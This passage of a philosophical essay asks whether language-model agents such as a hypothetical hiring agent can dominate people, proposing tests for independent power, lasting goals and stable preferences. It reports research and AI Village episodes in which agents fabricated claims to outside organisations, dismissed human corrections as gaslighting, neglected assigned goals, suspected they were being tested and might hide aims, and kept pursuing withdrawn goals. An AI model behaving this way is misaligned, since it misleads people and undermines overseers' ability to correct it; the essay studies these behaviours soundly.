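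The deployed system is therefore the best thing to judge, because Dana depends on whatever can drop her application, and only the whole system can do that. The assessor should still look inside the system to find where its goals come from, because a goal in the weights will remain after changes that would remove a goal written in a file.

"The system" should include the model, the harness and the stored files, but not the people who give it instructions. Their instructions are inputs to the system, even though the harness stores them. If the system included the managers who write the criteria, it would just be the firm, and it is already widely accepted that firms can dominate people.

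Asking the agent what it is will not help much. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may correctly state its name, role, constraints and goals at different moments even though they are never all active at once. For example, Robin could recite the firm's rule against penalising career breaks and then fail to apply it.

### Developers, owners and structures

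Many writers would say that people hold the power, however the system works. Maas (2025), in the thesis *Freedom in the Digital Age*, distinguishes the "shapers", who develop and deploy an AI system, from the "affected", who are subject to it. She argues that the shapers dominate the affected because the shapers make the decisions, because the systems are too opaque for anyone to be held properly to account, and because social and economic structures strengthen the shapers and make it harder for others to contest what they do. Consulting the public doesn't solve this if the shapers can ignore the answers. A chapter of the thesis compares the shapers to a benevolent dictator, as Sparrow compares a friendly superintelligence to one.

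By contrast, Maas describes domination in the abstract of *Making Sense of Digital Domination* as a relation between the AI and the person subject to it. The thesis gives a better account of cases where software only applies its owner's formula.

But her second reason creates a problem when the software is a language-model agent. If developers cannot explain or predict what a system will do, they are certainly to blame for releasing it into people's lives, but it is less clear that its decisions express their *will*. Opacity makes power harder to check, but it also weakens the case that the developer is exercising that power. Maas also groups developers with deployers, although they can do different things to Dana. The firm sets the criteria for this vacancy. The developer has probably never heard of the firm's applicants, but how it trains the model affects how every client's agent reads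 a CV.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, wants people to be able to hold both algorithms and their developers accountable. An algorithm and its developer could both dominate people, but Hamilton's example points to only one dominator. A man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser so that targeted adverts will not give away the surprise. He is guarding against the power of the advertising company, which targets him because it profits from the adverts.

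Structural theorists go further and deny that there has to be a particular dominator. Nineteenth-century labour republicans pointed to workers who must find *some* employer to live. Before they find one, no individual boss has power over them, yet they are not free to do without a boss. Gädeke describes a woman who avoids every relationship that would put a man in a position to dominate her, but still has no say in what her society requires of her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rafeeq Hasan holds that individuals as such never dominate. Some republicans argue similarly that letting users of Google, Facebook and Uber refuse consent or leave will not be enough while the markets and technical infrastructure behind these platforms stay the same.

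Lovett defends the standard republican reply, that structures only enable agents to dominate, by imagining an island where a few masters own many slaves. If the masters repent and sail away, the people left behind may still be hungry, but nobody dominates them any more.

The encyclopedia lists its "algorithmic boss", software that sets warehouse workers' targets and can cut their hours, among the possible cases of mastery without a dominating agent. The case fits all three accounts. Maas could say that the warehouse company dominates its workers through the software. A structural theorist could blame an economy in which the workers cannot afford to leave. And because the software generates its own standards of efficiency, someone could say that the software itself dominates the workers.

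Dana has to work, and one firm controls access to most of the city's jobs. Structural theories use these facts to help explain why Robin's power is so great. But the facts are the same whether Robin follows a rigid checklist or does as it likes, so to distinguish the two cases we have to look at what the agent contributes.

### The fixed-instructions test

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a computing system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A system that only applies rules its owners programmed is a tool, but one that has learned how to behave, and works at a speed and scale its owners cannot effectively control, may be exercising power itself. Lazar thinks ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear examples of systems that have power over their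 users. A system can have power without dominating anyone, but the rule implies that an assessor has to measure how much the system can do outside its operator's effective control.

One way to measure it is to hold the operator's instructions fixed and ask how much of the outcome still depends on the agent. For the staffing firm, the test could go like this:

1. Take a set of past vacancies with all their applications. Keep the prompt, tools and starting files exactly as they are.
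2. Run the same agent twice on each vacancy and count how many of the five names change. This is the noise.
3. Replace the model with another of similar ability, run the vacancies again, and count the changes from the first list.
4. Have several of the firm's recruiters follow the same instructions, and look for ways in which all the models differ from them.

Keeping the prompt fixed means keeping its persona and wording, because the firm wrote both. Assigned personas affect what models write. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier picked the correct persona out of 43 for 32.6% of texts, compared with 2.3% by chance. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites research in which the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did. A tester who reworded the prompt while changing the model could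 easily mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the model.

Now suppose the firm tries three instructions. The first is a checklist: "Send the five applicants with the most months of payroll experience, and break ties by date of application." The second is a scorecard: "Rate experience, reliability and communication from 1 to 10, count experience twice, and send the top five." The third is "Pick good people." The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

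| Instruction | Names changed, same model run again | Names changed, different model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Scorecard | 0.5 of 5 | 1.5 of 5 | 1 |
| "Pick good people" | 1 of 5 | 3.5 of 5 | 2.5 |

With the checklist, any competent model or a spreadsheet could replace Robin without changing Dana's chances, so the power is the firm's. With the scorecard, the firm decides what counts and how much, but the model decides whether Dana's letter deserves a 6 or an 8 for communication, which is enough to matter if she is near the cut-off. With "Pick good people", about half of the shortlist depends on which model the firm rented. The firm has power over whether Dana is considered at all, but the agent has much of the power over whether she is chosen.

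The noise in the second column should not count towards the agent's will. If Dana loses her place because a second run happened to turn out differently, that is something like losing a lottery, which may be an unfair way to fill a job but has no goals.

The comparison with human recruiters is needed because different models may have learned the same preferences. If every model marked down career breaks, replacing one with another would change nothing, and the test would wrongly attribute all the power to the firm. If recruiters given the same three-word instruction did not mark down career breaks, the models are adding a criterion that the instruction did not contain. The recruiters are an imperfect standard, since they may disagree about who is good.

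A model could also be carrying out its developer's will, just as Sparks and Jayaram's lending algorithm carries out the bankers'. If the developer deliberately taught its model to favour graduates of certain universities, Robin's preference for them is the developer's doing. But training often has effects that nobody chose. For example, researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began to express hostility to humans when answering unrelated questions. A preference that the developer did not intend and cannot readily remove is better evidence that the agent has a will of its own than a preference the developer trained it to have.

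The firm can also make the model's taste its own by choosing a model for that taste. Suppose it tries three models and keeps the one whose shortlists its biggest client likes best. The prompt is still only "Pick good people", but the firm has in effect given a much more detailed instruction by choosing that model. An assessor should ask how the operator chose the model as well as what it wrote in the prompt.

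For the algorithmic boss, the test would be to keep the company's order to reduce idle time but replace the software. If another program set nearly the same targets, the targets would be the company's, even though no manager had typed them in. If the targets varied widely from one program to another, the software would have real discretion.

An agent with discretion may still have no ends of its own. Robin may be trying to work out what the firm means by "good", as a new employee would. The assessor can test this by keeping the agent and changing the instruction, as List's condition of causal control suggests. If Robin has been rejecting people with career breaks, the firm can add "Ignore career breaks". An agent guessing at the firm's wishes should then stop, while one with its own ends might find another reason to reject the same people.

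### Who can switch it off

The firm can shut Robin down whenever it likes, which largely protects the firm from being dominated by Robin but does not necessarily protect anyone else. Someone who can end an agent's power at will, and with little disruption, is not dominated by it. But the disruption can grow. A firm that has dismissed its recruiters and promised shortlists within the hour might have to close for a month if it turned Robin off.

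Dana's position is different because she cannot use the firm's switch. The overseer on a Roman estate was often a slave himself, and the owner could replace him at any time. But the people the overseer could beat were still subject to both men's power, and the owner's power over the overseer protected them only if the owner chose to use it. The firm's switch is likewise not an external check for Dana, because it protects her only if the firm chooses to use it.

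The switch does affect how much of the power is Robin's. The overseer would have little power of his own if the owner stood beside him and approved every order, but a great deal if the owner spent most of the year in Rome. A firm has effective control if it would notice Robin dropping good applicants and could stop it before the vacancy closed. A firm that only reads a quarterly summary has a switch but not much control. Whether anyone examines individual decisions in time depends on how the firm arranges human review.

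What the firm would have to switch off also depends on where the agent's ends are.

| Where the ends are | What would remove them | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Retraining or replacing the model | The developer can retrain it; the firm can rent another |
| The role in the prompt | Rewriting the prompt | The firm |
| The running copy's internal states | Ending the session | The firm |
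| The system's stored files | Deleting or editing the files | The firm, or whoever hosts them |

If Robin's bias against career breaks is in its weights, ending today's session won't remove it. The firm can rent a different model, but the old one will keep ranking applicants for other clients. The developer could retrain the old model for everyone, though it has no more obligation to hear Dana's case than the firm does.

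A switch would protect Dana if she could get someone to use it for her. A tribunal that could hear applicants' complaints and order the firm to suspend Robin would be an external check, provided it acted while the job was still open.

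## Testing for memory and goals that last beyond one session

Ending a session destroys any aim that existed only in the running copy. If all of Robin's aims disappeared that way, Dana would have little to fear from it beyond the current vacancy, because she can come to depend on a particular will only if it lasts. It is less clear that Robin also has to remember her.

### The official who forgets

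An agent needs lasting goals to dominate people over time, but it doesn't need lasting memory. Suppose an official allots the stalls in a town's only market. Every night he forgets each trader he has met and each decision he has made, but his character stays the same. He dislikes people who argue, and gives them the worst pitches or none at all. The traders soon work this out and stop arguing. Because he wants the same things every day, he remains their master even though he thinks he is meeting them for the first time.

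Now suppose his character also changes overnight, so that he favours meek traders one day and loud ones the next. The traders are still at someone's mercy each morning, like the mugger's victim, but no particular will lasts long enough for them to learn to please it. Their lasting complaint is against the town for letting him allot the stalls.

Forgetting takes some power away from the first official. He can't spend a season driving one family out of the market, and he can't credibly threaten to refuse someone a pitch tomorrow for what they say today. But this protection is easily lost. If a trader's letter of complaint stays in the tray on the official's desk, he will read it every morning, dislike its author and arrive at the same punishment. The trader is then no better off than if the official carried a plan from day to day.

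A language model's weights can hold a lasting disposition like the official's, such as a dislike of applicants who query decisions, though whether models have preferences that steady needs a separate test. The weights cannot contain an aim about Dana herself if the developer finished training before she applied, but the firm's database can serve the same purpose as the letter. If her file records that she queried a ranking in March, Robin could drop her in June with no memory of its own. Clearing Robin's context protects her only if no record of the dispute reaches the new session. Dispositions can therefore replace memory wherever the operator's ordinary records supply the particulars, and an assessor who reads only the agent's own notes will miss this.

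### What survives the end of a session

Engineers describe an agent's memory in terms borrowed from psychology. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about building projects, defines *working memory* as the material for the current request, *short-term memory* as the conversation within one session, and *long-term memory* as whatever persists across sessions. It divides long-term memory into facts, past events and routines. There is no separate category for goals, so a lasting goal has to be stored as text among the other memories or in the model's weights.

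A longer context window only delays the point at which an agent loses its memory and goals. An agent may keep its goal in context through a session of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but at most a saved transcript remains afterwards.

Written summaries carry some information from one session to the next. AI Village, a public experiment running since April 2025, gives each of its agents a computer and a shared group chat. After about 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write down everything worth remembering. This note is added to the earlier ones, and a new session starts with all of them in its prompt. When the notes grow too long, the agent rewrites them. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that conclusions survive this process while the reasons and doubts behind them can get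 lost. A later session may then start with the note "I checked the document" but no record of how carefully it was checked.

Stored files can hold much more than a summary. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer, keeps its memory in ordinary text files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two layers, a running log for each day and a curated file of long-term facts, preferences and decisions. The agent can search its files for anything outside the current context, and the harness prompts it to save what matters before compressing a long conversation. *ZoneClaw* (2026) writes the first context of a session as C₀ = W ∥ u, where the stored memory W comes before the user's instruction u. A single line saved to memory in one session can therefore affect all the later ones.

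Consumer assistants increasingly save memories without being told to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, mostly saved things when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". From April 2025, a background process called "dreaming" also drew on past chats without a request. The 2026 version bases the whole memory system on this process and updates old entries, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. Users can read and correct a summary, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that they cannot see everything the system stores.

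A stored aim has no effect until something starts the agent. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a scheduled turn that needs no message from the user. A short file lists what the agent should check, and the agent can use its tools in response. By default the chat window does not show these turns. Business agents may instead start when an event occurs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, reports that six of 30 widely used products could react to a new email or a database change with nobody involved while the task ran.

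Finally, engineers can put memory into a model's weights by further training or direct editing. *Cost and Accuracy of Long-Term Memory in Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this with memory kept as text, which both OpenClaw and AI Village use.

| Mechanism | What survives the session | Who can read it | Who can erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Nothing, unless the harness saves a transcript | The operator, if there is a transcript | The operator |
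| Summaries | What the agent chose to note | The operator; in AI Village, the public too | The operator, or the agent when it rewrites them |
| Stored files | Notes, logs, settings and routines | The owner or administrator | The owner or the agent |
| Assistant memory | Mostly facts and preferences about the user | The user, in part; the company | The user, though the company may take up to 30 days to delete some of it |
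| Scheduled wake-ups | A task and a timetable | The owner | The owner |
| Changed weights | Whatever the training instilled | Nobody directly; testers infer it from behaviour | The developer, by retraining or restoring an older version |

Dana is missing from the last two columns, so a note that she is "difficult" could affect her for years without her ever seeing it.

### Remembering facts and keeping a goal

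Most memory research concerns facts, such as "Dana cannot work evenings." An agent can be excellent at storing facts without ever acting on a goal, such as "Keep Dana out of office jobs."

*AMA* (2026) describes two standard tests of memory across sessions. LoCoMo has ten very long conversations, each spread over 27.2 sessions on average, and LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Of these questions, 133 require combining several sessions, 133 involve reasoning about time, 78 depend on a fact that has since changed, and 30 concern a preference of the user's rather than the assistant's. A LongMemEval history is about 115,000 tokens long, while those in BEAM, a newer test, reach 10 million. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, a test in which a correct answer must also avoid memories that later events have made invalid. The paper compares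 six memory systems, all using the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the answers.

High scores on these tests would show that an agent can carry a goal across sessions, but not that it does. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) comes closer with a test called MERIT, although the tester still supplies the task. The agent acts in a simulated world and passes only if that world ends up in the right state. In the hard tier, a fact changes between sessions and the agent must act on the latest version.

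Outside the laboratory, too, an agent can store a rule and fail to follow it. In May 2026 the team behind AI Village asked its agents to improve their own memories. Claude Opus 4.7 had a stored rule telling it to check whether it had already sent a message, but it had sent duplicates anyway. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" (AI Digest, *Improve your memory!*, 2026). GPT-5.5 then wrote a script that blocked duplicate messages automatically. So finding "Keep Dana out of office jobs" in Robin's files would be alarming, but the assessor would still have to check whether the line changes whom Robin shortlists.

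It also matters who put the line there. AI Village's staff send the agents a new goal most weeks and repeat the current one in the system prompt, the instructions that open every session. A goal like that may last for months without being the agent's own. It becomes a standing goal, in the sense relevant to domination, only if the agent would keep pursuing it after the operator stopped supplying it.

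An agent can also adopt aims while doing its job, which fall between a reloaded goal and one it invents from nothing. During a project to reduce poverty, the Village agents offered a benefits checker to the charity Heifer International, which sent a polite and probably automated refusal. Kozobarich reports that the agents treated the reply as proof that the tool was useful, and wrote into memory that all future outreach should include this. By the end they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the checker for more than 100 million people. Nobody on the staff had asked for that policy. It served the assigned goal, though badly, and would have been stronger evidence of a will if it had outlasted the project.

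### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well agents keep to a goal within one long run by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, for example to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news stories then pushed it towards a competing goal, profit, without instructing it to switch. The stocks fell into two groups, so pursuing one goal meant neglecting the other.

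The main drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal when it is pressured. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a plainly worded goal, scores ran from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Adding a sentence saying that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

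A harder version told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a means of cutting emissions, and then return to cutting them directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying low-emission stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling what they had bought for the old goal than at buying correctly for the new one. The equivalent at the staffing firm would be an agent that stops excluding people when the firm withdraws an instruction, but never reinstates those it has already excluded.

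To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replies. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant.

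Newer models did better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o-mini. They then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and asked them to continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across settings. So if a staffing firm replaces its model halfway through a job, the new model could pick up some of the old one's habits by continuing from its log.

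Their "goal reversal" experiment comes closest to testing for a standing goal. An agent spent 15 steps maximising profit. The researchers then edited the system prompt, without sending a message about the change, so that it appeared to have always specified cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to cutting emissions at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched.

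Menon and colleagues leave open whether the two models kept pursuing the withdrawn goal because they failed to notice the new prompt or because they chose to ignore it. Failing to notice seems more likely, since extra reasoning helped the same model to switch, and overlooking a changed prompt is not enough to show a will. The old behaviour was also still in the context, so the experiment could not establish what would last into a new session. Drift in general is weak evidence that an agent has its own ends, because a drifting agent is following whatever its context contains. Never drifting from the prompt is not evidence of such ends either, since it only makes an agent a more dependable tool.

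### A test for standing goals

An assessor can adapt goal reversal by ending the session before removing the goal. For Robin, it could work like this:

1. Copy the whole system and fill it with fictional applicants. Add an instruction that the model would not follow by default and that is easy to count, such as "Where you can, choose people who live within two miles of the job." Run ten vacancies.
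2. End the session and save a copy of every file.
3. Delete the instruction from the prompt and from anywhere else the firm put it, including templates and schedules. Leave the agent's own notes alone.
4. Open new sessions with ordinary vacancies, keep the scheduled wake-ups running, and count the local applicants on each shortlist.
5. Repeat with the comparison copies in the table below, many times each.
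6. Tell the agent that the goal is over, and see whether it stops.

The figures here are invented.

| Copy of Robin | Instruction in prompt | Agent's notes | Local applicants in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still instructed | Yes | Kept | 4.5 |
| Instruction removed | No | Kept | 3.5 |
| Instruction and notes removed | No | Deleted | 1.5 |
| Never instructed | No | None | 1.5 |

In this example, the notes cause two of the five places to keep going to local people after the firm has withdrawn its instruction. Robin has a standing goal, though it came from the firm. If the last two rows were both high, the model would have favoured local applicants anyway. If the third row were well above the fourth, the goal would still be stored somewhere the tester had not checked.

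To look for a goal that the agent formed itself, the assessor should skip the planted instruction and let the copy work for several weeks. They can then search its notes for aims that nobody gave it, delete one, and see whether it comes back. The most serious result would be if the agent wrote the aim back into its files after the firm had told the agent to drop it.

### How the test misleads

An agent that finishes leftover work can seem to have kept a goal from an earlier session. If Robin has left a half-written email to a local applicant in the drafts folder, any competent agent might complete it. Testers can check for this by giving a copy of Robin the draft but none of the notes. Robin may also continue because it reasonably guesses that the firm still wants local people, which is why step 6 matters.

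Persistence can also come from the harness. According to *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw's standard template instructs the agent to read its recent logs. If an operator's template also contained "finish any open tasks", deleting a particular task from the prompt would still leave the agent with a general instruction to resume it. Persistence is harder to rule out in hosted services, because the tester may not control every copy of the data. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. The tester cannot inspect the deletion and has to rely on the company's account of it, though keeping the logs doesn't mean that the model can still use them.

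A negative result can be just as misleading, because the agent may have lost its note or failed to consult it. One Village agent forgot that it had a Twitter account and never tweeted again, but we can't tell from this whether it wanted to tweet. Reminding the agent of the facts ("these applicants live nearby") but not the goal would help testers distinguish bad memory from a missing goal. The test may also end before the agent has a chance to act, especially if someone has turned off its wake-ups.

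Finally, the agent may suspect that it is being tested. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, found that by late 2025 agents more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote of "December 31st, 2025 in this simulation" while working on the open internet. An agent with an aim it expected people to dislike might stop pursuing it while the test seemed to last. Watching ordinary deployments avoids some of this problem, but testers then lose the comparison copies.

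### What deployed agents resume

By late 2026, lasting memory was an ordinary product feature. OpenClaw's files load at every session, and *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) notes that the agent updates them without asking as it learns. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes them as persistent agents that retain context and keep working over time, and compares them to OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Meta's Muse. But *Agents of Chaos* reports that OpenClaw's continuity between sessions was "fairly unreliable" in early 2026, and InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that a later release changed the memory system.

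These products still get most of their goals from their owners. When the journalist Casey Newton tried a Dot, it turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer about his company's holiday policy, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A Dot like that could do a good deal of harm if the wrong person owned it, but it would still be carrying out its owner's tasks.

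AI Village offers better evidence because its staff sometimes withdraw a goal and leave the agents' memories in place. They did this in July 2025, when a contest to run the most profitable merchandise store ended and the agents were free to do whatever they liked. The agents spent much of the next two days repairing their stores, according to AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), a summary written by an AI model. The goal may have outlasted the instruction, but the agents also had other reasons to keep working. The announcement had mentioned that the stores would stay open, and about twenty minutes after the contest ended, human viewers pointed out that most of the shirts came in only one size.

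The agents had spent the same kind of break differently two months earlier. AI Digest's *Holiday* recounts that they had raised $1,984 of a $7,000 target for malaria charities, but instead of raising more, they wrote a collaborative science fiction story and began planning an event. In May 2026, when the agents had finished improving their memories and no new goal had appeared, they looked for the next announcement. One of them did so little else that the system nudged it four times for idling.

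The staff have also learned to end goals properly, which makes the later breaks less useful as tests. In December 2025 they let each agent choose its own goal for a week, but asked it not to continue the previous one and to record this in its memory (AI Digest, *Each agent*, 2025). The agents moved on to other things, but because the staff had in effect edited their notes, their behavior is weak evidence of what they would have resumed if left alone.

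Correcting a memory can be harder than closing a goal. Kozobarich describes how the agents spent a day searching for a document that did not exist. When humans told them so, they took this as gaslighting. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village that praised the group for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements". The staff could still have deleted the passage, but telling the agents the truth had not removed the belief. A job applicant trying to correct a false note in Robin's files would have much less power to do so than the staff had.

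The most suggestive cases from the Village are agents that neglected a goal while it was still in their prompt. Tekofsky reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 worked on spreadsheets for weeks instead of their assigned projects, and concludes that agents' "distinct proclivities" overrode explicit instructions. Nobody had given them a standing goal of making spreadsheets. The behavior lasted across many sessions and several projects, longer than any behavior seen during the holidays. It may still have been a habit that served no goal. GPT-5.2 had not shown it by the end of 2025.

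The origin of the habit is also unclear. The Village usually kept only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so Tekofsky cannot tell whether the habit is a trait of the model or an effect of that copy's notes. Giving a second o3 the same projects and an empty memory would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The staff later ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for four months, but they used a different harness and were comparing the two copies' competence.

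## Testing for preferences that hold across personas and tasks

Republican theorists object to a tyrant's unchecked power to interfere with his subjects, whether or not he wants the same things from day to day. If his wishes keep changing, his subjects have as much reason to fear him, and probably more, because they can't learn what pleases him. So it may seem odd to count stable preferences as evidence that an AI agent could dominate people.

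We know that the tyrant's whims all belong to one person. He remembers Monday's ban when he lifts it, he has his own reason for lifting it, and his courtiers can't change his tastes by giving him different instructions. We don't know any of this in advance about a language-model agent. Suppose Robin favours cautious applicants when its prompt describes a friendly coordinator, and bold ones when the prompt describes a tough headhunter. Robin may be a single agent that has changed its mind, or there may be no single agent, and each prompt may produce a different set of ends. In the second case, the firm chooses the ends when it chooses the prompt, so the firm holds the lasting power over Dana.

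Stability helps to tell these possibilities apart, because a preference that persists under a new persona and a new task without anyone asking for it probably comes from the model's weights. Instability is harder to interpret, since an agent with a good memory might have changed its mind, as the tyrant does. The assessor then has to check whether the preference changes with the operator's wording, which suggests it comes from the operator, or with the agent's own past experience while the wording stays fixed, which suggests it comes from the agent.

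### How to measure what a model prefers

Models struggle to rate things consistently on an absolute scale, so researchers usually offer two options at a time and record which one the model picks. They present each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, and repeat each question because answers vary. They then fit a set of numbers, called *utilities*, that best accounts for all the choices.

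A common method, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, treats the appeal of each outcome as varying around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability that the model picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has an average utility of 1, B has 0, and both spreads are 1, the model should pick A about 76% of the time. Adding the same amount to every utility changes nothing, so the researcher has to choose a zero point, for example by giving "no change" a utility of 0.

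To check the result, researchers hold back some choices and see whether the utilities predict them. They also look for circles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) ran these checks on seven models, with outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94% of the held-back choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that passes has a coherent ranking in the setting where researchers tested it, but it might have a different one in another setting.

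### Coherent values, until the task changes

The best-known claim that models have values of their own comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who had 23 models choose among 500 written outcomes in *Utility Engineering* (2025). *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models in that study made more coherent choices and that models from different families converged on similar values. The preferences held when the questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased or preceded by irrelevant text. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, including stable rates at which a model would trade one thing for another.

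Some of these values are unwelcome. Mazeika and colleagues found models that preferred their own well-being to that of humans. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes models that rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians. Presumably no developer intended these preferences. If one of them also appeared in hiring decisions, it would be strong evidence that the model had an end its operator had not given it, and it would affect applicants to every firm that rented a similar model.

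Trhlik and colleagues suspected that the earlier checks were too easy. Rewording a question doesn't change the model's task, but a deployed model is usually already working on a task. They told each of five models that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, and had to choose between two options along the way. In a fifth, neutral condition, the models saw only the question. The models made over 1.2 million choices in total.

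In one experiment, models chose which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Changing the writing task significantly changed a model's choices in 37% of comparisons. The figure was also 37% for Llama 3.3 70B, but rewording the question significantly changed that model's choices in only 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of its output did so in 5%.

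The other experiment used 50 outcomes, including averted deaths in seven regions of the world, sums of money won or owed, 100 elephants saved, a nuclear war, and the model's own shutdown. Each model's broad ranking was similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between two tasks, where 1 means an identical order. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. For money and human life, the factor was 1.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to the task, with a median factor of 3.68. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions, but in the neutral condition it didn't do so for any region.

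Two details of the method make these changes look larger than they are. The factor of 2.47 compares the extremes of five conditions, while the typical shift between any two of them was a factor of 1.55. Exchange rates are also ratios of utilities, so if one outcome is barely better or worse than "no change", a tiny shift in its utility changes the ratio by a large factor. This probably explains some of the largest changes, which exceeded a factor of 30, but it should affect the median much less.

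Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the reader expected. The second is a serious possibility, because a novelist can write a villain who prefers money to lives without changing her own values, and a video-blog script requires the model to speak as the user. So the experiments don't rule out that the models have steady preferences. But they do show that we can't assume an agent will act at work on the preferences measured by asking its underlying model bare questions.

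### How a shift can cost someone a job

Suppose Robin weighs up only two things, years of payroll experience and years spent on a career break. Let *r* be the number of years of experience that it takes to make up for one year's break, so that

score = experience − *r* × break.

Dana has six years of experience and took a two-year break. Ben has three years of experience and no break. When Robin writes a formal report for the employer, *r* is 1, so Dana scores 6 − 2 = 4 and beats Ben, who scores 3. The firm then decides that employers would like a chatty email instead. For the email, *r* rises to 2.47, so Dana scores 6 − 4.94 = 1.06. Ben still scores 3, and Robin sends his name.

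In both tasks, Robin prefers more experience to less and a shorter break to a longer one. An assessor who checked only the order of its preferences would call them perfectly stable. Dana loses her place once *r* passes 1.5, so even the typical shift, from 1 to 1.55, would displace her. Someone with ten years of experience and the same break would beat Ben either way.

Nobody intended this result. The firm changed the format to please employers and did not know this would affect who got the job, so the shift itself is poor evidence of a will, either the firm's or Robin's. But Robin counts a career break against people in every format, and if nobody told it to, that dislike could be its own. An agent's exact exchange rates can vary while its aims stay the same, just as a tyrant can hate a group more on some days than on others.

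For this reason, a factor of 2.47 does not show that models lack stable aims. The pattern of agreement that Trhlik and colleagues found should make us more doubtful that models have such aims. The models' preferences were most consistent about world events such as nuclear war, where nearly everyone has the same preference. They were much less consistent about whose death to prevent, which is closer to choosing between applicants.

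### One mechanism, many aims

A model's personas may disagree on the surface while sharing something underneath. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers had each model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates a task's utility from the activations:

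estimated utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that the researchers fit to the data, and *b* is a constant. We can think of *w* as a direction, since the estimate rises as the activations move in that direction. On tasks that were not used in the fitting, the probe's estimates correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

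Researchers trained this probe on the default Assistant and tested it on six other personas, including a mathematician, a strategist obsessed with influence, and an evil character. The evil persona's preferences ran slightly opposite to the Assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its estimates should have had about the same correlation with the evil persona's choices. The actual correlation was +0.24, which is modest but means the probe had picked up something that the two personas share.

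The researchers also used the direction to change Gemma's choices, adding it to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Switching from strong steering against a task to strong steering towards it raised the chance that a persona would choose it from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over the six personas. Even the evil persona chose benign tasks when steered towards them. This is evidence against the suspicion that the direction measures only how closely the model is following its persona prompt.

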